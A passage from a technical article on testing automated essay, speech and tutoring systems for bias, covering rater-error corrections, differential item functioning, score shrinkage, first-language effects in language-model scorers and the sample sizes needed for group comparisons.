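4. Use a Wald test, which weighs the estimated effects against their sampling error, to judge whether all of them could be zero.

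In the example, the human scores have a variance of 1.3 within each group and a covariance of 1 with the machine scores. Subtracting the error variance of 0.3 restores the slope to 1, and the group effect becomes 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.

### Why some responses need two ratings

With one rating per response, a tester cannot tell how much of the variation comes from the students and how much from the raters. A second rating lets the tester separate the two, but only if the responses that get one are chosen at random. Suppose a testing company sends only its hardest cases to a second rater. These pairs of ratings will disagree more than usual, and the tester might estimate the error variance at 0.5 instead of 0.3. The corrected slope would then be 1/0.8, or 1.25, and the regression would show an effect of −0.125, falsely indicating bias against the higher-scoring group. If the second rater can see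 the first rating, the pairs will agree too closely and the correction will be too small.

The same double-scored sample gives a better measure of overall accuracy. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) is the share of the variation in true scores that the machine scores account for:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and T) / Var(T)

The tester can't observe T but can estimate both parts of the fraction by subtracting the error variance from the corresponding figures for human scores. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses, for which they knew the true scores. They compared one scoring system with pairs of simulated raters whose agreement ranged from poor (a correlation of 0.40) to good (0.80). The system accounted for 80% of the variation in true scores. Without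 a correction for rater error, estimates of that figure ranged from 43% to 71%, depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 76% and 82%.

Raters may agree less about one group's work than another's. A lower QWK for English language learners could mean that the model scores their essays less accurately, or that the human scores for those essays are noisier. PRMSE can separate these explanations if the tester estimates the rater error variance for each group. An estimate pooled over all students is too small for the group whose raters disagree most. Both of Johnson and McCaffrey's tests assume that rater error has the same variance in every group.

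Loukina and colleagues found that the stability of the PRMSE estimate depends on the number of double-scored responses, not their percentage of the total. They recommend at least 1,000, or perhaps 500 where raters' scores correlate above 0.65. With 100 double-scored responses and poor agreement between raters, some PRMSE estimates were about 1.6. A true proportion cannot exceed 1, so the sample was too small.

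A language model's rating is a poor substitute for a second human rating, though it would be cheaper, because the correction assumes that both ratings come from the same pool of qualified raters. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), language models were consistently less reliable than trained people on four writing tasks, although combining them with at least one human rater improved reliability in some conditions. A language model may also make the same mistakes as the scoring model under test, and the correction would then treat those mistakes as part of the true score.

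### A model of both scores at once

The other test uses a structural equation model, a set of equations that links observed scores to a quantity nobody observes. It keeps the earlier equation for human ratings, H = T + ε, and adds one for the machine score of a student in group g:

M = γ_g + λ_g T + ζ

Here ζ is the part of the machine score that the true score does not explain. The constant γ_g raises or lowers every machine score in the group, and λ_g is the rate at which machine scores rise with true scores. The average true score, μ_g, may differ between groups.

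Separation requires γ, λ and the variance of ζ to be the same for everyone. The tester fits the model twice, once with separate values for each group and once with common values, and uses a likelihood ratio test to judge whether the separate values fit the data better than chance would allow. The size of the unfairness for a group is the difference between the average machine scores that the two versions imply:

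(λ_g − λ) μ_g + (γ_g − γ)

This test can pick up faults that the regression misses. If a model's errors are twice as large for one group but average out to zero, the regression shows no group effect, while the structural equation model shows a difference in the variance of ζ. But the tester has to assume that human and machine scores roughly follow a joint normal distribution, which is doubtful for a question with only three or four possible scores. Johnson and McCaffrey say that the effect of breaking this assumption needs more study. In *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring*, Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey (2022) offer another method, which matches students on an estimate of the true score built from the human and machine scores together.

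### Three reading questions

Johnson and McCaffrey tried both tests on three questions from a large reading assessment for middle-school pupils, all about a passage on an animal's habitat and behaviour. Question 1 asked for one piece of evidence from the passage, question 2 asked for two, and question 3 asked pupils to compare two positions and argue whether one was more persuasive. There were about 18,500 responses to each of the first two questions and 16,200 to the third. A second rater scored about 5% of them (roughly 800 to 900 per question), which should be enough given how closely the raters agreed.

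The scoring model was deliberately simple. It recorded which pairs of adjacent letters appeared in a response and used a regression to give each pair a weight.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two human ratings | 0.911 | 0.907 | 0.876 |
| Correlation between human and machine | 0.841 | 0.787 | 0.738 |
| PRMSE | 0.777 | 0.683 | 0.622 |
| Structural equation test (χ², 18 degrees of freedom) | 84.52 | 139.83 | 396.40 |
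| Errors-in-variables test (χ², 6 degrees of freedom) | 17.46 | 9.88 | 212.49 |

Every test result was significant at the 1% level except the errors-in-variables result for question 2, where p was 0.13. The results for question 2 may differ because the structural equation test is more powerful, as Johnson and McCaffrey suggest. The difference may also reflect unequal scatter, or scores that are not normally distributed.

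With samples this large, a difference can be statistically significant even if it barely changes a pupil's score. The next table therefore shows the errors-in-variables estimates in score points, relative to the average pupil.

| Group | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | −0.006 | −0.022 | −0.116 |
| Asian | 0.041 | 0.035 | 0.108 |
| Black | −0.007 | −0.001 | −0.084 |
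| Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | −0.018 | −0.009 | −0.095 |
| Hispanic | −0.002 | 0.005 | −0.060 |
| White | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.038 |
| Multiracial, not Hispanic | 0.012 | −0.007 | 0.066 |

On the first two questions, no two groups were more than 0.06 points apart. On question 3, for responses with the same true score, the model gave Asian pupils 0.22 points more than American Indian and Alaska Native pupils, on a four-point scale. The model was also least accurate on that question, where it left 38% of the variation in true scores unexplained.

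### Tracing the gap to features

To find the cause of the gap, Johnson and McCaffrey ran an errors-in-variables regression on each letter pair. It showed whether pupils from different groups used the pair at different rates in responses with the same true score. Multiplying that difference by the pair's weight in the model gives the pair's contribution to the gap.

The five letter pairs that most favoured Asian pupils were "pr", "ua", "id", "tw" and "mo". Four of them occur in words from the question, which mentioned "two distinct sides" and asked which was "more persuasive". Asian pupils repeated the question's wording more often, and this raised their scores from the model. They also used more distinct letter pairs, 127 on average against 82 for American Indian and Alaska Native pupils. The model gave positive weights to somewhat more pairs than it gave negative ones, so using more pairs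 tended to raise a score, and this alone accounted for about 0.07 of the 0.22 points. Experts in reading would need to judge whether either habit should raise a score, as restating a question can be padding or part of a clear argument.

Researchers call it differential feature functioning when a feature takes different values for equally skilled students in different groups. Earlier versions of the method matched students on the machine score, which can misidentify which features are biased. Suppose a model averages two equally noisy features, and one of them overstates a group's skill by 0.2 points while the other is fair. Among students with the same machine score, the biased feature will look 0.1 points too high for that group and the fair one 0.1 points too low. If both features overstate the group's skill by 0.2 points, both will look fair. Matching students on an estimate of the true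 score avoids this problem.

### When the raters share a bias

All of these corrections treat the raters' consensus as the right answer, which is reasonable if only a few raters are biased and the company assigns responses at random. Companies can also catch biased raters by mixing in validity samples, which are responses that several experts have already scored, and by using statistical models to find raters who are unusually harsh or lenient. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to language models that score essays, testing them for severity and for halo, the tendency to let a general impression influence every separate mark.

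None of these checks can detect a bias that the experts also share, such as the prejudice against a dialect in the earlier example. If raters in general take 0.3 points off for the dialect, a model that learns to do the same will pass both of Johnson and McCaffrey's tests, while a model that ignores the dialect will fail because it gives those students 0.3 points more than their "true" scores. Good agreement between raters doesn't rule out a shared bias either. Linacre (1998) warned in *Rating, Judges and Fairness* that high reliability can show that judges rate consistently without showing that they have measured the performance well.

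There is some evidence that raters have such biases, especially with speech. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) cites two papers from 2013. Winke and others found that raters were more lenient towards speakers whose language background they shared. A review by Lindemann and Subtirelu found that people's opinions of second-language speech often differ sharply from objective measures, such as how accurately listeners can write down what the speaker said.

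### Matching students on other questions

Testers can avoid relying on raters by matching students on questions that no rater scored, which is the standard approach to differential item functioning (DIF). The tester picks anchor items, which are questions presumed to be fair, such as the multiple-choice part of a test. Students with the same anchor score should do equally well on the question under study, whichever group they belong to.

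For this purpose, Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, adapted a method that compares odds at each level of the matching score. In the invented example below, a machine score of 3 or more on an essay is a "pass", and the tester has sorted 500 students by their multiple-choice scores.

| Multiple-choice score | Reference: pass | Reference: fail | Focal: pass | Focal: fail | Odds ratio |
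|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 30 | 25 | 75 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 2.0 |
| High | 120 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |

Overall, 67% of the reference group and 37.5% of the focal group pass. Testing specialists call this raw gap of 29 percentage points impact, and Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, stress the need to distinguish it from DIF. Much of the gap here arises because more of the focal group had low multiple-choice scores. But the reference group also has twice the odds of passing at every level. The Mantel-Haenszel estimate combines the levels:

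α = Σ (reference pass × focal fail / N) ÷ Σ (reference fail × focal pass / N)

N is the number of students at each level. The sums are 30.8 and 15.4, so α is 2.0. ETS converts this to a scale on which zero means no DIF and negative values mean that the question is harder for the focal group:

Δ = −2.35 ln(α) = −1.63

Briggs's *Differential Item Functioning* gives the usual ETS categories: A (negligible) for an absolute value below 1, B (moderate) for 1 to 1.5, and C (large) for above 1.5. According to Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics*, ETS also requires a C question to have DIF significantly greater than 1 on this scale. With only 500 students, the example does not meet that condition, so the question would get a B.

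ETS uses a companion method, standardization, to describe the size of the difference. It averages the gap in pass rates across the levels, weighting each level by its number of focal students. In the example, the result is 15.5 percentage points, a little over half the raw gap.

For a scoring model, it helps to run the analysis twice, once with the machine's scores and once with the human scores. If DIF appears only in the machine's scores, that suggests the model is the source. If it appears in both, the raters may be biased, the question may be flawed, or the groups may really differ in a skill that the anchor items do not measure. The last explanation is often plausible for essays, because they test more than multiple-choice questions do.

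The method also depends on the anchors. As Briggs points out, if every question is biased against the focal group, no score from within the test can separate bias from a real difference in ability. Random error in the anchor scores can also create false DIF, as noisy ratings do. With an anchor reliability of 0.90 and groups half a standard deviation apart, the false effect for a perfect measure would be 0.05 standard deviations, less than half the effect in the earlier example. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning*, examined when matching on observed scores is equivalent to matching on ability itself. Holland and Thayer had shown that the two can be equivalent under the Rasch model, in which questions differ only in difficulty.

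### Later grades and new panels

A tester can also check the scores against evidence from outside the test, such as later grades in writing courses. If students from the focal group earn better grades than other students with the same machine score, the machine has probably under-scored them. If their human scores also under-predict their grades, the raters may have under-scored them too.

This comparison assumes that the later grades are fair and depend on the same skill. If a lecturer dislikes the same dialect as the raters, the lecturer's grades will seem to support the raters' scores. Grades also exist only for students who enrolled, and enrollment may have depended on the score being tested. Random error in the machine scores makes the higher-scoring group's grades look better than predicted even when the scores are fair. Under-prediction is therefore stronger evidence of bias when it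 affects the lower-scoring group.

The tester can have new panels rate a sample of the responses again without seeing names, schools or the original scores. The panels should differ in background, and for a writing test at least one should include qualified readers who know the students' dialect. If the panels agree, a shared bias is less likely, though they may all have learned it from the same training. If they disagree, the true score depends on who counts as a qualified rater, and the test's designers have to settle what the scoring criteria mean before anyone can judge the model. Even without names, dialect and accent can reveal a student's background to the raters. Transcripts would hide a speaker's accent, but panels could not use them to judge pronunciation, which many speaking tests measure.

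### DIF in a test of spoken English

Kwako, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Gender and Racial Bias*, applied DIF analysis to machine scores for one speaking question from an English proficiency test. Seven American states use the test for pupils who are learning English. The 9,505 responses came from pupils in grades 2 and 3, and half the responses lasted less than five seconds. The researchers transcribed them with Google's speech recogniser and trained BERT, an early neural language model, to score the transcripts from 0 to 2. They then compared girls with boys, and speakers of six other home languages with Spanish speakers, allowing for overall proficiency. For each comparison, they tested whether the question was harder for one group and whether it distinguished strong from weak pupils equally well in both.

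None of the 14 tests was significant, for machine scores or for human ones. The difference in difficulty for Vietnamese speakers came close, with a p-value of 0.0025 against a threshold of 0.0018 after correction for the number of tests. The researchers set the overall error rate at 2.5%, and at the more common 5% the same correction would have flagged this difference. They also dropped 642 responses for which the recogniser returned no text. Some were silent, but in others the pupil spoke too quietly for the software. If quiet speech was missed more often in some groups, the analysis could not have detected it.

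Kwako and colleagues drew no general conclusion from one short question, and expected more bias in longer answers and among older pupils. Their next study supported this. It covered 15,000 pupils in grades 2–3 and 9–12, with ten first languages and three speaking questions for each age band. The researchers matched pupils on their listening, reading and writing scores so that speech ratings would not affect the matching. In grades 9–12, the human scores of the other nine language groups differed from those of equally proficient Spanish speakers by an average of 0.196 standard deviations, ignoring the direction of the differences. That is moderate DIF on the researchers' scale, although chance variation can raise an average that ignores direction. Most of the differences disadvantaged Spanish speakers. Using BERT's scores instead of human scores added only 0.025 standard deviations to the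 average.

A tester who compared BERT with the raters would have seen that small increase and might have approved the model. Nearly all of the difference was already in the human scores, and BERT had reproduced it.

It is harder to say whether the raters were biased. BERT's scores showed the same pattern even though it used only transcripts, which do not record accents, so the pupils' words must have differed somehow between the groups. Pupils who match in reading, listening and writing may differ in how well they speak, and the questions may also have assumed experiences more familiar to some groups. Kwako and colleagues do not rule out prejudice against accents, because pupils with different accents may also have worded their answers differently, and a model trained on the raters' scores could have learned to penalise that wording.

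## Testing across levels of prior achievement

Kwako and colleagues matched pupils on their listening, reading and writing scores so that differences in proficiency would not look like effects of home language. Students at the same level of achievement also form a subgroup, and those whose scores have consequences, such as extra teaching or a repeated course, are often weak writers.

### Shrinkage at the ends of the scale

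A fair model can fail the SMD check because training a model to minimise squared error makes its scores closer to the average than the true scores are, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose ten essays have identical features, and two of them deserve a 6, five a 5 and three a 4. The single score with the smallest total squared error is their average, 4.9. Each essay that deserves a 6 therefore gets a score 1.1 points too low, and each one that deserves a 4 gets a score 0.9 points too high. No essay can deserve more than a 6, so nearly all the model's errors on the best essays are underestimates, and nearly all its errors on the worst are overestimates. The average error over all students can still be zero.

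Language models that score essays from written criteria, without training on scored essays, show the same pattern. Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, gave the official scoring criteria to 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had them score 1,000 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10. On a six-point scale, the models gave an average score of 2.15 to essays that human raters had scored 1, and 4.00 to essays that the raters had scored 6. The models gave 97% of essays a 2, 3 or 4, while the raters gave those scores to 85%. One model, Kimi-K2.6, had an average error of −0.01 points, but its scores were also bunched toward the middle of the scale.

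Rater error explains some of this compression, because an essay scored 6 is more likely than most to have had a lenient rater. The average human score was 2.94, and the published agreement between raters on these essays is 0.745. If the released scores have a reliability of 0.745 too, the average true score is about 5.2 for essays rated 6 and about 1.5 for essays rated 1. Rater error would then explain around two fifths of the discrepancy at each end of the scale. The figure for the top score is also uncertain because only ten essays received a 6.

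A small set of human scores can undo much of the compression. Rangel and Davalos used 100 scored essays to set the cutoff for each score on a scale that combined the three best models with essay length. On the remaining essays, this method gave a 5 or 6 to 71% of those that raters had scored 5 or 6, compared with 9% for the best uncorrected model. It also gave a 1 to 45% of those that raters had scored 1, up from 21%. But much of the improvement came from essay length. Length alone, calibrated in the same way, had a QWK of 0.688, higher than any open-weight model. A correction that rewards length will also favour students who pad their essays, and the researchers advise against using it for consequential decisions.

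Scored examples may be a safer remedy. The scoring system in *MADRAG* (2026) retrieves essays with known scores and gives them to the language model as a guide. Its average error was about one point on writing that at least one rater had given the lowest or highest possible score, compared with more than 1.5 points for versions without retrieval or debate between models. Debate alone reduced the error much less than the examples did.

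The most capable models may compress scores less, but there is little evidence yet. Rangel and Davalos tested four Anthropic models on 50 essays, and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, reached a QWK of 0.748. A sample of that size would contain only about four essays scored 5 or 6.

### How achievement can look like language

Since accuracy varies with achievement, a model's accuracy will differ between groups with different levels of achievement, even if it is equally accurate for students at the same level. The differences in achievement can be large. In TOEFL11, a public collection of essays from the TOEFL test of English, ETS released each essay's score only as a low, medium or high band. The low band contains 26.9% of the essays by Arabic speakers and 1.4% of those by German speakers.

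Suppose a model places 60% of low-band essays and 80% of all others in the correct band, whatever the writer's first language. Its overall accuracy for each language is then:

Arabic: 0.269 × 60% + 0.731 × 80% = 74.6%

German: 0.014 × 60% + 0.986 × 80% = 79.7%

The five-point gap is real because Arabic speakers are more likely to get a wrong score, but the model has no language-specific error. Improving the scoring of weak essays in general would close the gap. A developer who instead collected more essays by Arabic speakers at every level might waste much of the effort.

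Differences in achievement can also conceal a language effect. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) tested a version of Google's Gemma 3 model on all 12,100 TOEFL11 essays, which include 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. Gayed had further trained, or fine-tuned, the model on 480 scored essays on two topics not in TOEFL11. It agreed with the ETS band on 77.8% of essays, with a QWK of 0.702, and was off by two bands on only two essays. Accuracy hardly varied across the eight TOEFL11 topics.

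Overall accuracy hardly varied by language either, ranging from 75.6% for Italian speakers to 79.8% for Turkish speakers. But the differences between languages within bands were large. The last column of the table shows, in standard deviations, how far the model's scores for each language were above or below the average for essays in the same band.

| First language | Share rated low | Share rated high | Accuracy, low band | Accuracy, medium band | Accuracy, high band | Offset within bands |
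|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1.4% | 61.2% | 20.0% | 63.6% | 85.6% | +0.55 |
| French | 5.7% | 41.8% | 46.0% | 76.4% | 79.3% | +0.32 |
| Hindi | 2.6% | 58.4% | 34.5% | 79.3% | 79.8% | +0.29 |
| Spanish | 7.2% | 41.6% | 44.3% | 84.2% | 75.1% | +0.11 |
| Turkish | 8.2% | 35.8% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 74.4% | −0.01 |
| Italian | 14.9% | 28.5% | 53.7% | 83.9% | 70.6% | −0.01 |
| Telugu | 8.5% | 31.5% | 46.8% | 89.2% | 68.6% | −0.10 |
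| Chinese | 8.9% | 25.0% | 57.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% | −0.23 |
| Arabic | 26.9% | 18.1% | 59.5% | 89.8% | 59.3% | −0.24 |
| Japanese | 21.2% | 17.1% | 63.9% | 91.9% | 51.6% | −0.34 |
| Korean | 15.4% | 23.0% | 74.0% | 88.5% | 57.7% | −0.34 |

The model was right about 85.6% of high-band essays by German speakers and 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers. In the low and medium bands, it was more accurate for the Japanese speakers. A single tendency explains both results. The model gave German speakers higher scores than Japanese speakers in the same band, which pushed German medium-band essays up into the high band and Japanese high-band essays down into the medium one. (The 20% for German speakers in the low band comes from only 15 essays.)

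Gayed also found that, in every band, speakers of the four western European languages scored 0.21 to 0.33 points higher on the five-point scale than speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The number of training essays from each language group does not seem to be the cause. Korean and Spanish speakers wrote similar numbers of the 480 essays, 56 and 52, but their offsets had opposite signs.

### Are the bands too broad?

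Each band covers three possible scores. The low band runs from 1.0 to 2.0, the medium band from 2.5 to 3.5 and the high band from 4.0 to 5.0. If European writers in the medium band had mostly earned 3.5 and East Asian writers mostly 2.5, an accurate model would show a gap between them. Gayed accepts this as one possible explanation and says that it cannot be distinguished from bias using the public data.

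The table gives some support to the innocent explanation. Ranking the groups by offset gives almost the same order as ranking them by share rated high, with a rank correlation of about 0.96. Broad bands would produce this pattern, since a group with many high-band essays probably also has more essays near the top of each band. A bias against weaker groups would also produce it, so the size of the gaps matters.

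A rough calculation shows how much of each gap the bands could explain. If the scores for each region follow a bell curve matching its shares of low, medium and high essays, the averages are about 3.6 for the European group and 3.1 for the East Asian group. The raters' scores for the two groups would then differ by about 0.02, 0.08 and 0.15 points within the three bands. Rater error adds to these differences because true scores lie closer to the group's average than the raters' scores do. If the raters' averaged scores have a reliability of 0.80, the differences in true scores are as follows.

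| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Estimated gap in true scores |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.22 |

On these assumptions, real differences in proficiency explain about half of the gap in the low and medium bands and nearly three quarters in the high band. With a reliability of 0.70, the estimates rise to 0.16, 0.21 and 0.25, still less than the full gaps. Because of shrinkage, even a fair model would also reproduce only part of a true gap. The broad bands therefore leave real proficiency differences uncontrolled, but those differences probably don't explain the whole offset. ETS could settle the question by releasing the original scores, or someone could have a sample of the essays rated again.

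### Plotting error against achievement

With finer data, a tester can start by plotting the average machine score minus the average human score against prior achievement, with a separate line for each group. If the lines slope down together, shrinkage affects the groups equally. If they are parallel but separate, the model scores one group higher relative to human raters at every level. If the distance between the lines changes, the difference between groups depends on prior achievement, which statisticians call an interaction.

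A regression can test for all three patterns:

M − H = β₀ + β₁A + β₂G + β₃(A × G) + e

Here A is prior achievement in standard deviations from the average, G is 1 for the focal group and 0 for the reference group, and e is the remaining error. Shrinkage makes β₁ negative. β₂ is the group gap for a student of average achievement, and β₃ is how much the gap changes with each additional standard deviation of achievement.

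Leaving out the interaction can hide a serious fault. Suppose β₂ is −0.05 and β₃ is −0.10. Focal students one standard deviation above average lose 0.15 points relative to equally able students in the reference group, while those one standard deviation below average gain 0.05. If the focal group's average achievement is half a standard deviation below the mean, these effects cancel out to an average gap of zero. This pattern could arise when the training sample contains few strong writers from the focal group. A straight-line regression can also miss a gap that appears only at the two extremes, so it helps to check the plot as well.

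The measure of achievement must be independent of both scores under comparison. Testers often sort essays by the human score, H, because they already have it, but any error in H then affects both the sorting and the difference M − H. In the earlier example of a perfect model, true scores have a variance of 1 and rater error has a variance of 0.3. M − H is then the rater error with its sign reversed, and regressing it on H gives a slope of −0.3/1.3, or −0.23. The perfect model therefore appears to score strong work too low and weak work too high. Sorting by the machine score has the opposite fault and can hide shrinkage. In the example of the ten essays, the model gives every essay 4.9, so they all fall into one group, and the average human score is also 4.9, so the group's average error is zero.

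Last year's test results or the multiple-choice part of the same test avoid both problems, because their errors are unrelated to this rater and this model. They still need the same care as anchor questions, because they contain random errors and may share a bias with the new test.

Sometimes the tester needs to measure a different skill separately. *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations* (Feser and Tschisgale, 2026) used 116 short explanations by German ninth-graders of why two astronauts can hear each other only when their helmets touch. A physics education expert rated each explanation for understanding and, separately, for language quality, ignoring spelling. The researchers compared the ratings of understanding with scores from nine trained models and two OpenAI language models. For all 11 models, weaker language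 was associated with a higher chance that the model under-scored the student's understanding, although not every result was statistically significant. Each one-point drop on the five-level language scale multiplied the odds of under-scoring by between 1.3 and 3.9. Shrinkage is an unlikely cause, because it should push weaker writers' scores up if they also tend to understand less physics. One expert made both sets of ratings from the same texts, so the two measures are less independent than separate tests would be, but a second expert rated about a third of the texts and agreed closely.

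### Reliability at different levels

Scores can be right on average at every level of achievement but less consistent at some levels than at others. The 2014 *Standards* therefore call for test developers to report the standard error (the typical size of a score's random error) at several score levels unless they have evidence that it is constant across levels.

Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, reviews earlier findings on struggling writers. Wilson and colleagues (2019) found that machine scores reached a reliability of 0.90 with two essays per genre for most writers, but struggling writers needed four or five. Chen, Hebert and Wilson (2022) found that machine scoring was more reliable than human scoring except for struggling writers, for whom human scoring was more reliable. A school that replaced its human raters with a machine could therefore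 get more reliable scores overall but less reliable scores for struggling writers.

Gui's own experiment examined a different property of essays, how predictable their wording is. Gui built 24 versions of an essay scorer and measured how much an essay's score depended on the choice of version. Dependability, the share of variation in scores that reflects the essays themselves, fell from 0.88 for essays with the most predictable wording to 0.84 for those with the least. The drop is small, and it provides little evidence about weak or strong writers because Gui did not group the essays by score.

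Like QWK, reliability coefficients are lower for a group whose true scores vary less, even if the random errors are the same size. Struggling writers' true scores may vary less, so testers should also compare standard errors.

### When tutoring software misjudges slow learners

Tutoring software makes a similar estimate each time it decides whether a student needs more practice. The usual method, knowledge tracing, uses a student's earlier answers to estimate whether the student has learned a skill, or how likely the next answer is to be right. The classic version, Bayesian knowledge tracing, uses four probabilities for each skill: that the student knew it at the start, learns it on a given practice question, guesses correctly without knowing it, and slips and answers wrongly despite knowing it. The software typically ends practice on a skill when the estimated probability that the student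 knows it passes 95%.

If developers fit one set of probabilities to all students, those probabilities describe an average learner. Corbett and Anderson, who introduced the method in the 1990s, noticed that it overestimated the knowledge of below-average students, who then got too little practice. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, measured the effect in a simulation where slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill at each question and fast learners had 30%. A model fitted to an equal mix of both estimated the chance at just under 10%, about twice the true rate for slow learners, so it was too quick to count a few lucky guesses as learning.

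| Rule for ending practice | Slow learners who had not learned | Fast learners who had not learned |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| A correct model for each type | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% |

Requiring five right answers nearly eliminated the gap, but students who had learned the skill then did about ten unnecessary questions each, compared with four or five under the three-answer rule. Even the single model was far fairer than giving everyone the same amount of practice, which would have required an average of 46 unnecessary questions per student to make the gap as small. Separate models didn't help when the simulated students learned gradually but the method assumed they learned all at once. In that case, slow learners finished practice with a 45% chance of answering correctly, and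 fast learners with a 56% chance.

The same error appears in a milder form in data from real students. Stinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied 8,549 users of MATHia, a maths tutoring program, in *Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing for Math Learners of Different Reading Ability*. They classed about a quarter as weak readers, using an estimate from each student's first session, and compared the predicted and actual shares of correct first attempts.

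| School year | Weak readers: predicted | Weak readers: actual | Others: predicted | Others: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 70.8% | 68.7% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| 2022–23 | 67.9% | 67.3% | 73.3% | 74.8% |

The typical size of the errors did not differ significantly between the groups, so the model would have passed a test of accuracy alone. But the groups' errors went in opposite directions, and the model overestimated weak readers in both years. Stinar and colleagues describe the lower predictions for weak readers as a slight bias against them. Comparing those predictions with the students' actual answers suggests instead that the software might move weak readers on too soon.

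Newer neural models still show such differences. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested four of them on 15.9 million answers to maths questions. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen wrong one. All four were 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points less accurate for British pupils whose families' low income entitled them to free school meals or extra school funding. The model with the best overall accuracy had the largest gap. The poorer pupils also answered fewer questions correctly (53% against 60%), and the study did not match pupils on achievement, so differences in achievement may partly explain the gap. On separate data from the Open University, accuracy did not differ significantly by students' earlier qualifications.

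Predictions from general-purpose language models can be much less accurate for struggling students. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) gave four open-weight models a student's earlier maths answers and asked whether the next answer would be right. Llama-3.3-70B correctly predicted 85.4% of the right answers but only 12.6% of the wrong ones. If those rates held for every student, its predictions would be correct 71% of the time for a student who gets 80% of questions right, and 34% of the time for one who gets 30% right. Newer models may do better.

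### Unequal accuracy and unequal learning

A prediction error harms a student's learning only through what the software does next. Tutoring software could estimate every student's knowledge equally well and still leave slow learners behind if the course ends before they have had enough practice. It could also misjudge beginners more often than other students but help them most, because they have the most to learn. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, warn that making next-step predictions fairer may not be enough to make tutoring equitable.

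Testers also have to decide what counts as equal learning. If weak and strong students gain the same amount, the gap between them stays the same. Doroudi and Brunskill set a stricter standard, under which all groups should reach the same level of knowledge, even if some take longer.

Before-and-after scores alone cannot show whether low or high achievers gain more from tutoring. Some of the students with the lowest scores on the first test had a bad day, and their scores will tend to rise on the second test without any teaching. Testers need a randomised control group so that they can compare tutored with untutored students at each starting level.

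*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei. The students all took a five-month programming course with the same chatbot tutor. Half of them, chosen at random, worked through a fixed sequence of problems, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest. On a final exam without AI, the adaptive group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. The benefit was 0.215 for students who called themselves beginners and 0.008 for those with some experience. It was also larger in less selective schools than in more selective ones (0.173 compared with 0.039).

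The evidence that this tool narrows gaps is weaker than the contrast between beginners and experienced students suggests. The reported p-values imply that the difference between the two groups, about 0.21, has a standard error of around 0.14. Chance alone would produce a difference that large more than one time in ten. Chung and colleagues say that regressions with an interaction term gave consistent results. The trial compared two ways of ordering problems, so it cannot show whether the chatbot itself helped beginners more or less than others.

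Other recent trials provide less evidence about prior achievement. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,383 people to an hour of AI tutoring, an hour of human tutoring or no tutoring for the GRE. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than no tutoring, an effect statistically equivalent to that of human tutoring. The researchers adjusted for scores on a first test, which makes the conditions comparable but still gives one average effect for everyone. An exploratory analysis of the strongest quarter of students on the maths section compared AI tutors with one another, and Google's Gemini models had four of the five highest average gains.

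*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports results from trials of an AI tutor for GCSE science in England, broken down by Pupil Premium status, which marks disadvantage and is only a rough guide to achievement. The estimated benefit differed by 0.57 marks between Pupil Premium students and others, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.25 to 3.39. The average benefit was between two and three marks in each subject, so the trials could not rule out a difference between the groups as large as the average benefit.

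## Small groups, overlapping groups and many comparisons

Tests of scoring models are often as inconclusive as the GCSE science trials, because the groups that testers worry about most tend to be small.

### How many students a comparison needs

Suppose a tester puts human and machine scores on scales with a standard deviation of 1, and the two correlate at 0.75. The variance of M − H is then

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.75 = 0.5

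which gives a standard deviation of about 0.71. For a group of n students, the average difference has a standard error of 0.71/√n, and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction.

| Students in the group | 95% margin | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.20 | 17% |
| 100 | ±0.14 | 29% |
| 200 | ±0.10 | 52% |
| 400 | ±0.07 | 81% |
| 770 | ±0.05 | 98% |

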